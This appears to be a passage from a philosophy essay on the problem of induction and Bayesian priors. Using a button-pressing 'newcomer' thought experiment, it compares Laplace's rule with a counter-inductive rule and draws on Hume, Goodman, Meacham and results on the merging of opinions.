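The newcomer must also have some disposition to respond to what it sees. Suppose we list its probability of a light after every possible series of presses. Multiplying the probabilities of the results in a sequence gives the probability of that sequence, and these sequence probabilities are its initial credences about the button. A newcomer who learns by probabilities therefore has a prior, even if it has never thought about one. It can't first observe the presses with no prior and then choose how to learn from them.

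Every newcomer has to start somewhere, including the backwards newcomer and the one who stays at 1/2 for ever, so it would be unfair to criticize Laplace's newcomer merely for doing so. But this doesn't make any particular starting point right.

Eagle follows Hume in explaining our starting points without claiming to justify them. Natural selection may have given us an instinct to learn quickly from repetition, and scientists learn further standards from their teachers and colleagues. This plausibly explains why people's expectations are so similar. But it can't reassure Adam, because the instinct's usefulness to our ancestors is a reason to trust it tomorrow only if the future resembles the past.

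### One required starting point or many permitted ones

If no argument identifies the correct prior, many priors may be acceptable. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, compares the view that rationality requires one prior with views that permit several, or even every consistent one. He imagines an agent who has just come into existence and asks what credence it should have that several thousand chickens are nearby. It is hard to believe that rationality requires 0.7, 0.1 or any other exact number.

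Goodman's emerald example suggests that not every consistent prior is acceptable. Most of us think that anyone who has seen only green emeralds should be more confident that all emeralds are green than that all are grue. If every consistent prior were acceptable, someone could reasonably be more confident that all are grue. Meacham thinks such intuitions largely don't settle whether only one prior is acceptable or several are, but he thinks we have strong reason to rule out some consistent priors, because credences should match known chances.

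But that requirement doesn't exclude the backwards newcomer. It can believe that the chance of a light changes after every press, just as the chance of drawing white changes when someone adds balls of the opposite colour after each draw. Its credences then match the chances it believes in.

Eagle raises two problems for the view that only one prior is acceptable. Its defenders must deny that reasonable people can disagree about what a piece of evidence shows, and they must say which prior is right. Some reply that the right prior exists even if we can't identify it. This reply may be consistent, but it wouldn't help the newcomer predict the eleventh press.

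One objection to permitting many priors is that it makes beliefs arbitrary, since a scientist who had trained elsewhere might have acquired different standards and drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. Eagle answers that adopting a standard means regarding it as a guide to the truth, and that nobody can compare standards from a neutral position. This explains how a person can keep their standards after learning that other people have different ones. But the backwards newcomer could give the same answer, so it doesn't help us choose between the two newcomers.

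More evidence won't always make reasoners agree, either. Mathematicians have proved that two reasoners' opinions will merge under certain conditions, one of which is that they give zero credence to the same hypotheses. The two newcomers don't meet this condition, because the backwards newcomer is certain that the share of lights will settle at exactly 1/2, and Laplace's newcomer gives that zero credence. After a million lights, Laplace's newcomer is almost certain of another, while the backwards newcomer is almost certain of darkness. Eagle adds that even where the theorems apply, they don't establish how long agreement will take.

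The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology describes an approach that permits many priors but requires that evidence can correct them. Whichever of the possibilities under consideration is true, a reasoner should eventually become and remain confident of it, if any prior can achieve this. The backwards newcomer fails this test if the button has a constant 0.9 chance of producing a light, because its probability of a light will settle near 0.1. Laplace's newcomer fails if the button works like the urn with added balls of the opposite colour, because it can't detect that the results depend on one another.

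A newcomer with equal credence in the two rules can learn which one fits the button. Ten presses that all produce light favour Laplace's rule by 3,628,800 to 1, while ten that alternate between light and darkness favour the backwards rule by 6 to 1. Keeping both possibilities open is a good reason to reject the backwards newcomer's prior, and it doesn't require us to assume that the presses are exchangeable.

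It still doesn't provide what Adam lacked. As with Popper's rival laws, ten lights are no evidence against a rule that agrees with Laplace's for the first ten presses and then switches to the backwards rule. A prior could also give backwards predictions for the first million presses and sensible ones only afterwards, and still satisfy a requirement about the long run. To expect a light at the eleventh press, the newcomer must begin with the opinion that such reversals are unlikely, and Hume's argument applies to that opinion too.
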